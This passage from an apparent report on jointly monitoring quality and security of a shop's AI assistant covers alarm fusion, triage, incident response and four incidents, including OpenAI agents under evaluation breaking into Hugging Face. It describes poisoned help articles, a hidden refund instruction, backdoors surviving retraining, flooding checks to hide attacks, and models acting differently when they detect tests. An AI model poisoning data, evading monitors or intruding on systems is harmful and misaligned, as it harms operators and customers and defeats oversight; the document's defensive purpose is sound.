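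Time windows need care because quality problems can take weeks to surface. The intruder changed the descaling article on 13 March, but the customer complained on 2 April. If staff match alarms by arrival time, a one-day window will miss the connection, while a 30-day window will also include hundreds of unrelated events. Staff should instead use the time of the bad reply, which the assistant gave only eight hours after the edit.

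Some related alarms don't match exactly. Two accounts might have different names but nearly identical addresses, or an attacker might move to a new network address halfway through an attack. In *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, Skinner and Valdes (2001) adapted ideas from combining sensor readings to link security alerts that match closely but not exactly. The same approach could link quality alarms to security alarms, though looser matching will also create more false links.

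Linking alarms also shortens the queue. The forty poisoned articles might produce forty edit alerts and a dozen failed answers, all of which belong in one case. The 300 false alarms from Polish customers could also form one case, and a reviewer who notices the common language can deal with them all at once.

### Letting one alarm trigger a closer check

An alarm from one detector can also decide where staff spend effort on the other kind of check. The chain can't afford to examine every account-hour closely, but it can examine the 1,009 that trip the security detector. Suppose a stronger model judge reads the replies, tool calls and retrieved documents from each of these. It confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. Staff receive

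9 × 0.90 = 8.1 real alarms and 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 false ones,

so about 14% are real. That is a lower share than the 21% from requiring both alarms, but staff catch 8.1 attacks instead of 5.4. If each check costs 5p, the daily bill is about £50, compared with £5,000 for checking all 100,000 account-hours.

The gain comes from examining each suspicious case in detail instead of waiting for the ordinary quality detector to flag it. For example, a judge given both the delivery notes and the refund would have a good chance of detecting the refund attack, which the routine quality score misses.

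In the same way, a quality alarm can trigger security checks, such as a search for recent edits to the articles used in a bad answer. These database searches use few resources, so the chain can run them for all 2,000 quality alarms a day.

An alarm from one detector can also make the other more sensitive for a while. Suppose a contractor logs in from an unfamiliar device and edits several articles. The chain could lower the CUSUM alarm level from 5 to 3 for the next week for reference prompts on those articles' subjects. CUSUM would then detect a rise in failures from 5% to 10% after about 140 prompts instead of 240. False alarms would be roughly seven times as common, which is tolerable for a few subjects over one week but not for the whole system.

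Attackers can exploit triggered checks. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that an attacker can inject artificial drift during a stable period, causing a false alarm and making a learning system adapt when it shouldn't. A rival could send the assistant thousands of strange questions about gas cookers to use up the day's closer checks while a real attack went ahead elsewhere. The chain should limit how many checks one group of accounts can trigger. It also shouldn't let a drift alarm automatically retrain a model or reset a baseline, because the new baseline might include the attacker's traffic.

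### Calculating a joint score

Staff can combine the detectors' results more precisely with likelihood ratios. The ratio for a result is

P(result, given an attack) / P(result, given no attack).

A security alarm has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so it is 90 times as likely during an attack as at other times. A quality alarm has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. The absence of an alarm is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.10, for the security detector and 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41, for the quality detector.

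If the errors are independent, staff multiply the odds of an attack before any alarm (10 to 99,990, or about 1 to 10,000) by the two ratios.

| Security detector | Quality detector | Combined ratio | Account-hours a day | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 90 × 30 = 2,700 | 25 | 21% |
| Alarm | Silent | 90 × 0.41 = 37 | 984 | 0.4% |
| Silent | Alarm | 0.10 × 30 = 3 | 1,980 | 0.03% |
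| Silent | Silent | 0.10 × 0.41 = 0.04 | About 97,000 | 0.0004% |

The top row gives the same 21% as before, but the score also ranks the other cases. A security alarm alone is about twelve times as likely to be real as a quality alarm alone.

Many systems add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) used a rule of this kind, published by Chair and Varshney in 1986, to detect sepsis in newborns. The rule gives more weight to more reliable detectors, adds a term for how common the condition is, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

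When alarms are weighted by reliability, one very precise alarm can outrank two noisy ones that agree. Suppose a check for unapproved changes to the system prompt catches only 5% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one account-hour in a million. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.000001 = 50,000, so its alarm alone puts the chance of an attack at about 83%.

A likelihood ratio also distinguishes unusual activity from activity that resembles an attack. If the assistant received almost no questions on Christmas Day, a detector that flags anything unusual would raise an alarm, though a drop in traffic is rarely a sign of an intruder. *A Likelihood Ratio Detector for Identifying Within-Perimeter Computer Network Attacks* (2016) gives this as one reason its likelihood-ratio detector outperformed a simple anomaly detector. However, staff need a description of how attacks behave to use a likelihood-ratio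 detector, and a new kind of attack may not fit that description.

### What can make the score wrong

According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), this kind of score is optimal only if the detectors' errors are independent and their detection and false-alarm rates are known. The chain is unlikely to meet either condition fully.

If 300 harmless account-hours set off both detectors, the correct ratio for a joint alarm is 0.54 / 0.003 = 180. Multiplying the detectors' separate ratios gives 2,700, which overstates the odds of an attack fifteenfold. Once the security detector has raised an alarm, a quality alarm only doubles the odds of an attack, because the quality detector also flags 60% of real attacks and 30% of false security alarms.

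Staff can correct for this by estimating a ratio for each combination of results instead of multiplying. The chain can estimate the denominator from its own logs, since nearly all account-hours are harmless. The numerator is harder to estimate because it depends on how attacks behave, and the chain may have only a handful of confirmed cases. If it has seen ten attacks and both detectors caught five of them, the true share of attacks that both catch could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%.

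The rates also change. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent, partly adversarial, and affecting both attacks and ordinary traffic. A score based on last year's attacks may therefore be badly wrong today. Staff can still use it to decide what to examine first, but they shouldn't treat "21%" as a measured probability or let software block accounts on the basis of the score.

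### Attacks that only one side can see

The joint score cuts the odds of an attack by more than half when the quality detector raises no alarm. This is reasonable for a poisoned help article, which should produce bad answers, but not for the hidden refund instruction, because the quality detector raises no alarm whether or not that attack is happening. For the refund attack, the likelihood ratio for no quality alarm should therefore be 1, which would put the chance of an attack after a security alarm at 0.9% instead of 0.4%.

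The chain can deal with this by calculating separate scores for different kinds of attack. A score for poisoned documents could use edit records and answer quality, while a score for refund fraud could use tool calls and account history but not the reply's quality. Axelsson similarly noted in 1999 that detectors have to tell several kinds of intrusion apart as well as decide whether one has occurred.

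Stolen API keys, copied weights and distillation can also leave every reply correct, so waiting for a quality alarm would mean ignoring them indefinitely.

An attack can also trigger a quality alarm without a security alarm. A dishonest employee might edit a help article at midday, from the usual computer, with permission to make changes. The security detector would flag nothing, and the first sign might be a wrong answer about descaling. If the provider's model has been altered, the replies may again be the chain's only evidence. So although a quality alarm alone is weak evidence of an attack, it doesn't rule one out.

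Sometimes neither kind of routine monitoring is enough. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested a system that used indirect signs to monitor fraud detection before confirmed outcomes were available. One test left the input data unchanged but gradually altered the fraud labels, lowering the recorded fraud rate from 3.6% to 0.2%. The system detected nothing in any of five monitoring periods. An attacker could exploit the same gap by changing which transactions were fraudulent without changing their general appearance. A second detector that relied on the same inputs wouldn't close the gap.

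### Matching the threshold to the staff

A threshold is useful only if someone can examine the alarms that pass it. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to examine, 50 alarms take almost 17 hours, a full day's work for at least two people. The chain can start from the workload its staff can handle, such as 50 alarms a day, and set the threshold so that about that many pass.

*Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) states this choice mathematically. For a fixed false-alarm rate, ranking cases by likelihood ratio and flagging those above a cutoff catches the most attacks. The paper also notes that *n* yes-or-no detectors can produce at most 2ⁿ different scores. Two detectors therefore sort cases into only four large groups, so the cutoff can't be set precisely.

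If the two detectors' errors are independent, staff who can check 50 account-hours a day can examine all 25 with joint alarms and 25 of the 984 with only a security alarm. They find about 5.5 attacks a day. If both detectors raise false alarms on the same 300 account-hours, 50 checks cover only a sixth of the joint alarms, and staff find fewer than one attack a day. That is still about twice as many as they would find by checking 50 security alarms at random.

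Detectors that report a degree of suspicion make the ranking much finer. A CUSUM score of 12 deserves more attention than one that has just passed 5, and ninety refunds in an hour are more worrying than six. The chain should keep these numbers rather than reduce them to "alarm" or "no alarm" before combining them.

The ranking should also account for possible harm. For example, a joint alarm might have a 21% chance of being a fraudulent £50 refund, while a security alarm has a 0.4% chance of being an intruder in control of an administrator's account, which would cost £100,000. Ranking by likelihood alone would put the refund first, but its expected loss is about £10, compared with £400 for the intrusion.

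For the same reason, staff should use agreement between detectors to decide which alarms to examine first, not which to discard. The chain could give 35 of its 50 places to the highest-ranked alarms and 10 to serious alarms from only one detector. The last 5 could go to alarms chosen at random from the rest, which would give staff a chance of finding attacks that the ranking puts too low. Unexamined alarms should stay in the records so that they can move up the list if a later alarm points to the same document or account.

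### Evidence from combined systems

Few published studies measure whether combining quality and security signals works better than using either alone. The main types of monitoring Naveed and colleagues identified cover data, model behaviour, operations and responsible use, and attacks are only a small part of these. *FMMO* (2026) combines only quality signals (estimated performance, drift and changes in a model's explanations). *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls for matching each kind of attack to the records that could reveal it, but it is a position paper. Many organisations may not have two sets of alarms to combine. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few can reliably assess output quality in production beyond error rates and delays.

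Some commercial products display both kinds of signal. In *Real-time EDR and monitoring for any emerging threat to your AI systems*, Phadke and Leybzon describe a product that shows attack alerts from AIShield beside drift and performance measurements from WhyLabs. They work for the two companies and report no measured improvement.

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested whether drift alarms coincide with poisoned data. They fed network traffic to models that learn continuously and poisoned some of the training samples. In one test with random noise in 40% of the samples, the detector raised 24 drift alarms, and one of them matched a poisoned sample. When they changed labels instead, no alarm matched a poisoned sample. One type of model produced 13 alarms both with clean data and with 40% of the labels changed, so the number of alarms did not indicate whether an attack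 was under way.

The matching test may have been too strict, however. If 40% of samples are poisoned, about ten of 24 alarms placed at random in the same stream would fall on poisoned samples. A drift detector may also react some time after the poison affects the model. The study therefore supports its warning that drift isn't proof of poisoning, but it can't show that drift alarms are useless as a clue.

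*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant measurements, taken from applications in which several AI agents work together, for example to plan a trip or analyse house inspections. One detector examined records of how the agents ran, such as delays, token counts and tool failures, and another examined the text the agents wrote. Each detector learned to reconstruct data from more than 2,000 normal runs and flagged new runs that it reconstructed badly.

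The team tested the detectors on two quality failures, invented facts and bias, and on several attacks, including prompt injection and poisoned documents. Each test set contained 200 runs, half of them faulty. A combined detector used the condensed output of the first two detectors. In another experiment, the team merged the raw data before processing it. The table shows the published results averaged over seven tests with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model.

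| Signals used | Accuracy | Faulty runs caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running records only | 71% | 79% | 38% |
| Text only | 77% | 79% | 25% |
| Combined after separate processing | 75% | 77% | 27% |
| Combined before processing | 79% | 82% | 23% |

The main combined detector did slightly worse on average than the text detector alone. On poisoned documents, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 72% for text, because the running records added mostly noise. Merging the raw data avoided that problem and beat the text detector by about two percentage points overall, though it was worse than the text detector at finding invented facts. The team also didn't pair a dedicated quality detector with a dedicated security detector, since both detectors were meant to find any kind of fault.

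Such systems still raise far too many false alarms to handle rare attacks. At the rates in the last row, the chain's 100,000 account-hours would produce about 8 real alarms and 23,000 false ones. An ordinary update could push the false-alarm rate higher. When Solomon and colleagues gave the trip-planning agents a new weather tool, the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. After a change as large as a new tool, the chain would have to retrain the detector before relying on its alarms.

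The team also had a language model review each alarm and name its cause. This removed about 60% of the false alarms on average, which supports using an inexpensive detector to trigger a closer check. But the reviewing model often labelled attacks as hallucinations (facts that a model invents). If the chain routed alarms by these labels, many attacks would go to the quality team as ordinary mistakes.

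## Finding the cause of an alarm and responding to it

An alarm tells staff that something may be wrong, but not whether they need an engineer or a security analyst. If they assume a fault, they may repair the damage and leave an intruder inside. If they assume an attack, they may shut down a working service because of a typing error. They can begin with the same steps in either case:

1. Preserve the records.
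2. Check that the monitor itself works.
3. List recent changes by the deployer and the provider.
4. Rerun the reference prompts.
5. Compare hashes of the model, prompt and settings with the approved ones.
6. Find out which users, documents or servers the problem affects.
7. Contain the problem, restore the system and report what happened.

If a problem is doing serious harm every minute, staff should contain it before looking for the cause. An assistant that wrongly issues ninety £50 refunds an hour costs its operator £4,500 an hour. Turning off the refund tool takes seconds and destroys no evidence.

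### Preserving the records

Suppose 30 of the shop's 100 daily reference prompts fail one morning instead of the usual five, and many of the wrong answers concern guarantees. If an engineer immediately restores last week's documents, the failures might stop within minutes, but the restoration could overwrite the altered text and its edit history. Staff might then be unable to find out who made the change or which customers received wrong advice.

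Before changing anything, staff should copy the failed replies and their log records, the live system prompt and settings, the current documents and their histories, and the login records for the same period. They should also suspend automatic deletion and ask the provider to do the same, because its logs may expire sooner. If they have to isolate a server, they should disconnect it from the network without restarting it, because a restart erases its memory.

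The fault continues while staff make the copies, but the delay usually does little harm. The shop sends about 60 replies an hour, so if the fault spoils 2% of them, a half-hour delay causes fewer than one extra bad reply on average. In a hospital, where one wrong answer could injure a patient, staff should switch to a manual process first and then copy the records from the idle system.

### Checking the monitor

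The engineer then reads ten of the failed replies. If they are all login errors, the test account has probably expired. If the replies look correct, the fault may be in the judge, which staff can test with the saved anchor replies.

The expected answers may also be out of date. If the shop extended its guarantee from two years to three on Monday, the assistant's replies could be correct. The engineer should check with whoever sets the guarantee policy before changing the expected answers to match the replies. Changing them without checking would stop the alarm, but if an intruder had altered the documents, later replies would be tested against a false answer.

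A monitor can also miss a real fault. If customers complain while every reference prompt passes, staff should check whether the prompts go through the same software, settings and servers as customers' questions.

### Listing the changes and testing them

The list of changes should start a few days before the failures began, because some changes have no effect until the system receives a particular question or heavy traffic. The failures may have begun well before the alarm. On a CUSUM chart, the last time the score was zero is a good estimate of when they began.

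On the shop's side, the list covers documents, the system prompt, settings, tools, filters and search software, including anything staff removed. The provider may have changed the model version, its serving software, its safety filters or the restrictions on the shop's account. The shop has to ask the provider about most of these changes.

Suppose the list shows that an engineer shortened the system prompt on Monday afternoon, the provider released a new model version that evening, and staff edited 16 documents over the weekend. The engineer can set up a copy of the system, undo one of these changes at a time, and run the 100 reference prompts three times in each configuration.

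| Configuration | Failures in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything as it is on the live system | 90 |
| Previous system prompt | 87 |
| Previous model version | 93 |
| Previous documents | 16 |

If the runs are independent, a count of 90 would often vary by up to 16 through chance alone, so chance can explain the small differences in the second and third rows. The documents are clearly the cause. To find which one, the engineer can restore half of the 16 documents, see whether the failures stop, and keep halving the group that contains the faulty document. This takes four rounds, because 2⁴ = 16. The engineer can often find the document sooner by checking the record of which documents each failed reply used.

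Halving works only if a single change is responsible. If two documents contain the same false guarantee, restoring either one alone may not stop the failures. The engineer should then start from the known good state and add the changes one by one until the failures return. This test shows which change caused the failures, but not whether anyone meant harm by it.

### Comparing hashes

The list contains only recorded changes. To find others, staff can hash the live prompt, settings, documents and model file and compare the results with hashes of the approved versions. They should store the approved hashes where an intruder in the live system can't reach them.

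If a file has changed and nobody approved it, staff should treat it as a security incident until someone explains the change. If the change was approved, an ordinary mistake is more likely, although a dishonest employee could have approved it. If no file has changed, staff should check what the hashes don't cover, such as customers' inputs, saved memories and the provider's servers. Sotiropoulos suggests an automatic alert whenever someone updates a fraud detector's model or data outside the approved process, which would prompt this check as soon as the change happens.

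ETSI requires Developers to publish hashes of any model components they make available to others. The shop can't check the provider's model this way, but staff can run an identity test instead. ETSI also recommends that Developers keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works. Sharing the log with the organisations and people who use the model is optional.

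### Finding who and what the problem affects

Staff should compare bad replies with good ones from the same period, because what the two groups have in common can't be the explanation. They should compare rates as well as counts. A server that handles 20% of the traffic should produce about 8 of 40 bad replies, so if it produced 36, it is a strong lead.

| What the bad replies share | Where to look next |
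|---|---|
| A starting time, across all users and subjects | Model version, system prompt, settings |
| One subject | Documents, and tools that supply the facts |
| One user or business | Saved memory, conversation history, restrictions on the account |
| One server, region or cloud platform | Routing, hardware, serving software |
| One product, while others with the same model work normally | The software around the model |

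Finding the extent of the problem also shows the shop whom to warn. The shop should not wait for a complete explanation before correcting advice that could damage a machine or hurt someone.

### Telling drift from poisoning

If the system learns from new data, staff also have to decide whether a decline comes from drift or from poisoning. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and cyber security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, gives a rule of thumb. A gradual change is more likely to be drift, and an abrupt, dramatic one is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant results.

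The speed of a change isn't enough to identify its cause. The guidance lists a data feed switching from miles to kilometres as one cause of drift, and that could ruin a model's predictions overnight with no attacker involved. Another is a merger, after which staff use data in new ways that an AI system might mistake for a security threat. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can poison data slowly, or on one narrow subject.

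Faults are much more common than attacks. Suppose in one year a company has 20 abrupt declines in output quality from bad updates and 30 gradual ones from drift. It also has three attacks, two of which cause abrupt declines and one a gradual decline. An abrupt decline then has a 9% chance of being an attack (2 in 22), and a gradual one has a 3% chance (1 in 31). The speed of a decline is useful for deciding what to investigate first, but most abrupt declines in this example are still caused by faults.

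### Retraining or freezing the model

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, and NSA recommends doing so regularly. But if the recent data contain poisoned examples, retraining teaches the model what the attacker intended. Suppose the shop retrains its image model every month on photos of damaged goods and the decisions made about them, and a group of fraudsters gets 60 false claims approved. If those approvals go into the next training set as correct answers, the new model will learn to classify such photos as real damage.

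Freezing the model avoids this but doesn't correct the drift. Suppose the frozen model's accuracy falls by one percentage point in a month because the shop has begun to sell glass kettles. At 2,000 photos a month, the model would make 20 extra errors, and staff could check the kettle claims by hand while it is frozen. The harm from retraining on poisoned data is harder to estimate and to undo. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data removed a backdoor only slowly.

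A short freeze is therefore usually safer while staff investigate. They can keep the current model in use, set the recent data aside and inspect them. If they decide to retrain, they should start from a model version that predates the suspect data. They should test the new model on photos whose condition people have confirmed before it replaces the old one. They should also keep the old model in case they need to go back.

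If complaints take up to six weeks to arrive, the shop could also always hold new data for six weeks before training on them, which would give it time to remove many false examples. The model would always be six weeks behind, but staff could release some data early, such as photos of items that customers returned and staff examined. NSA similarly advises organisations that collect web pages to randomise the order of collection or freeze edits long enough for someone to review them, because an attacker who knows when a page will be copied can plant false edits just beforehand. If a shop retrains on the first of every month, an attacker can time false examples in the same way.

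The guidance also contains several checks that reduce the risk of retraining, although it doesn't discuss how they conflict with its advice to use the latest data:

- **Before every training run,** developers should clean the data and look for anomalies. They should also verify the database's certificate and, if it fails, abandon the run and audit the whole database.
- **Whenever data change,** the person who made the change should sign the new version, and the system should record it in a ledger that nobody can rewrite.
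- **When data come from outside,** developers should check hashes to make sure that nobody has altered the files since their publication.

Signatures and hashes can show that someone changed the data after it was stored, but not that the data was true to begin with. A fraudster's photo would have a valid signature if the shop's own software accepted it and signed the record.

NSA also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues found that their backdoor needed about the same number of poisoned documents even as the amount of clean data grew, so adding clean data may not help.

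The shop's assistant doesn't train on conversations, but its staff can make a similar mistake by using software to turn recent conversations into new help articles. Those articles may preserve what the attacker has done.

### Restoring a known good state

The UK Code requires System Operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems (provision 5.3) and recommends that they make sure they can restore a known good state (5.3.1). ETSI has the same two provisions and also requires Developers and System Operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan.

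For a chatbot built on another company's model, Sotiropoulos advises backing up the system prompt, prompt templates, retrieval store, details for accessing the provider's model, and other settings. The backup should include embeddings, the lists of numbers that the search software uses to match questions with passages. If the shop restored its articles but kept the old search index, the assistant might still find the poisoned text. For a fraud detector, he recommends keeping the latest clean dataset and model versions, along with a manual process to keep the business running until a tested version is back in service.

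The latest backup may already contain the intruder's changes. In the descaling case, the intruder changed the articles on 13 March, and the customer complained 20 days later, on 2 April. If the shop kept nightly backups for only 14 days, every one of them would contain the false instructions. Keeping one backup a week for a year would solve this at little cost. The shop could then restore the articles from the last backup made before 13 March, compare them with the current ones, and put back the edits that staff had made since.

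Sotiropoulos warns that a known good state is particularly hard to maintain for a model that learns continuously. Restoring a version from three weeks ago removes three weeks of useful learning along with the attack. Sometimes no clean version exists, for example because the original training data was poisoned, and the developer has to train a new model. ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It requires them to record where public training data came from, and recommends including at least the source and collection time so that they can check whether a reported attack reached their datasets.

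Restoring files doesn't lock out the intruder, so in the descaling case staff also have to change the contractor's password, end any open sessions and check what else the account did. Meanwhile, they can take the suspect articles out of the search without deleting them, and pass questions on those subjects to a person. Sotiropoulos recommends preparing a way to switch off automated replies temporarily. After restoring the system, staff should run the full set of reference prompts and a new one based on the question that exposed the problem. They can let the assistant answer questions again before giving it back the refund tool.

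### Reporting the problem

A provider can act on a report more easily if it can reproduce the fault. The shop should send request identifiers, times, the model version, the prompt and settings, and the replies it expected and received, instead of writing that the model "seems worse". It should also say how often the fault occurs, since a fault in 1 request out of 100 will probably not appear when an engineer tries the prompt once.

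Staff may have to send the first report before anyone knows the cause, especially where the law sets a deadline. In it, they should state what they have confirmed, what they suspect and what they are still checking. If they never find the cause, they should record the case as unexplained, because closing it as "drift" would hide it from whoever investigates the next alarm about the same document or account.

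### How the steps would have worked in four incidents

In three recent incidents, users noticed the problem before the companies involved had explained it. In the fourth, the victim's security monitoring detected it.

| Incident | First sign | Who noticed | Time to find the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Worse replies | Users | More than five weeks from the first bug until Anthropic had identified all the causes |
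| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Weaker and more forgetful replies | Users | Nearly seven weeks from the first change to the last repair, and over a week to confirm one of the causes |
| Grok, May 2025 | Political remarks in unrelated conversations | Users | Less than two days from the change to a public explanation |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Related security signals | Hugging Face | Two to three days to contain the intrusion, and about another week to identify whose agents were responsible |

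### Claude's three bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its replies had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), staff could not at first tell these complaints apart from the normal variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs.

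From 5 August, the first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers misdirected many more. Two more bugs arrived with updates in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other could make the model drop the most likely next word. Engineers fixed or reversed the faulty changes between 2 and 12 September, though the routing fix took until 18 September to reach every platform. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that staff had identified the root causes.

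Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in Claude's quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It could therefore pass a test that scored only the final answer despite making errors along the way. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

A better list of changes might have helped staff find the causes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the same day as the traffic change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. Another bug came to light when engineers removed a workaround from December 2024, thinking they had fixed the original problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault.

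Grouping the complaints by server would also have been useful, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there for follow-up questions. Some people therefore had a run of bad replies while others had none. The share of requests sent to the wrong server also differed between platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Investigators had trouble reading the affected conversations because Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to them. They also struggled to reproduce one bug, because it could appear on one request and not the next, and it behaved differently when they switched on debugging tools. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

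Some users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose. Anthropic replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The detailed account of the bugs makes an accident plausible, but outsiders can't fully check it. An identity test could have shown outsiders that Claude's outputs had changed, though not why. The sudden rise on 29 August also shows a weakness in NSA's rule of thumb, under which such an abrupt change suggests an attack.

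### Claude Code in 2026

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began to report worse results in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned for less time by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
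| A new line in the system prompt told Claude to keep its replies short | 16 April | 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Complaints also outlasted some of the causes. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on users' anger about Claude's performance. By then, Anthropic had already dealt with the first two changes and had not yet made the third. Staff who compared complaints only with that week's changes would have missed the cause.

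The second bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Staff then had trouble reproducing it because they were running two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the bug in most sessions. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public. Reference prompts should take the same route as customers' questions for the same reason.

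By deleting the reasoning, the bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text from earlier requests. Anthropic believes this made some customers reach their usage limits faster. A customer who saw only the higher usage might reasonably have suspected a stolen key.

To investigate the third change, staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that the instruction to be brief had lowered performance by 3%, though weeks of earlier testing had shown no decline. The instruction had this effect in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it in an older version might not have revealed the decline.

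Anthropic could quickly rule out a fault in the model service because customers who reached the models directly through its programming interface had no such decline. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, also concludes that the complaints were justified but that the software around the models was at fault. A deployer that uses the programming interface, such as the shop, would correctly have seen no change in the responses to its reference prompts.

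### The change to Grok's prompt

xAI's statement about the Grok incident, which VentureBeat reproduces, says that someone made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, a Wednesday. Users noticed that afternoon that Grok was bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to NBC DFW, CNBC's reporters got the same kind of answer from several accounts, which made a problem with one user's history unlikely. By Thursday morning Grok's answers had changed, and xAI published its explanation late that day.

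A hash comparison should catch this kind of incident fastest. Software that compared the live prompt with the approved one every minute could have raised an alarm by 3:16 a.m., hours before users noticed. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit got around it, so a check on the live prompt would have added a second safeguard.

Staff should check a language model's explanation of a fault against the logs, because the model can produce a fluent explanation without any access to the cause. On Wednesday, Grok's replies to users said that it appeared to have received instructions to discuss "white genocide" in South Africa. SAN's *Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* reports that later replies attributed the fault to a technical glitch and incorrectly weighted instructions in its training data. This later explanation conflicts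 with xAI's account.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok's remarks stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. Deletion limited their spread, but it also removed public evidence of how many conversations the change had affected. xAI may have kept copies, but outsiders had to rely on screenshots and reporters' tests.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on employees' changes and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious edits, provided that the published version is the one in use. VentureBeat notes that xAI did not name the person responsible or show exactly what they had changed. The company had therefore explained which component failed, but not who changed it or why.

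### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real threats from noise in its security alerts, and it detected the attack from a connection between several alerts. Investigators then used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events.

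Accounts of when the attack started differ slightly. Fortune (2026) dates the whole attack from 9 to 13 July, while the security company Rescana dates the entry into Hugging Face's systems to 11 July and containment to 13 July. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports about two and a half days inside the systems, which fits entry on 11 July.

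Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. It said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this was the right degree of certainty for a first notice. The company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and afterwards corrected the duration of the attack and its description of the datasets. If the company had waited for a final account, its advice to replace access tokens would have reached users at least 11 days later.

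The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 21 July, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the break-in. Rescana writes that OpenAI had found supporting evidence in its internal logs on 18 and 19 July. It is less clear when OpenAI first noticed something unusual. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's first statement said its security team had found anomalous activity but gave no date. Smith also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took several days to make the connection. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

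Each company held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on its systems but not who was running it, while OpenAI had the agents' logs. OpenAI also brought in outside investigators. According to OpenAI (2026), the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of what the agents had done, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research worked on an independent assessment of the agents' behaviour.

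The delay before OpenAI made the connection also shows why companies need to keep logs for more than a week. If the activity began on 9 July and OpenAI searched its logs on 18 July, a company that kept logs for a week would have lost the first two days.

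## Testing whether the combined monitoring works

A month without alarms can mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitoring missed a problem. Staff can measure how much the monitoring misses by planting problems in a test copy of the system, where no customer can receive a wrong answer.

### Setting up the exercise

The test copy of the shop's assistant should have the same documents, system prompt, settings, filters and alarm levels as the live one, and its alarms should go to the same people. Its refund tool should record refunds without paying them. To simulate ordinary traffic, software can replay two weeks of old customer questions with personal details removed. It can reuse saved replies wherever the planted problem wouldn't change them, so the shop pays for few new calls to the model.

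The copy shouldn't look like a test. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in ordinary use. An account called "security-test-3" could also alert the staff to the test.

One person, the organiser, plants each problem and writes down its cause and starting time. Nobody who handles alarms knows the schedule, but they should check with the organiser before they contact customers or the authorities. The organiser can begin with three problems:

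- For a harmless quality fault, the organiser puts the old help article with the 30-day returns period back into the retrieval store, through the normal approval process.
- For a simulated poisoned document, the organiser uses a contractor's account at 2 a.m. to rewrite the article on descaling kettles so that it gives the wrong dose.
- For a simulated bulk-query account, a script sends 5,000 questions in a day. These can receive saved replies, because the alarm depends on the questions, so the provider sees no traffic that looks like distillation.

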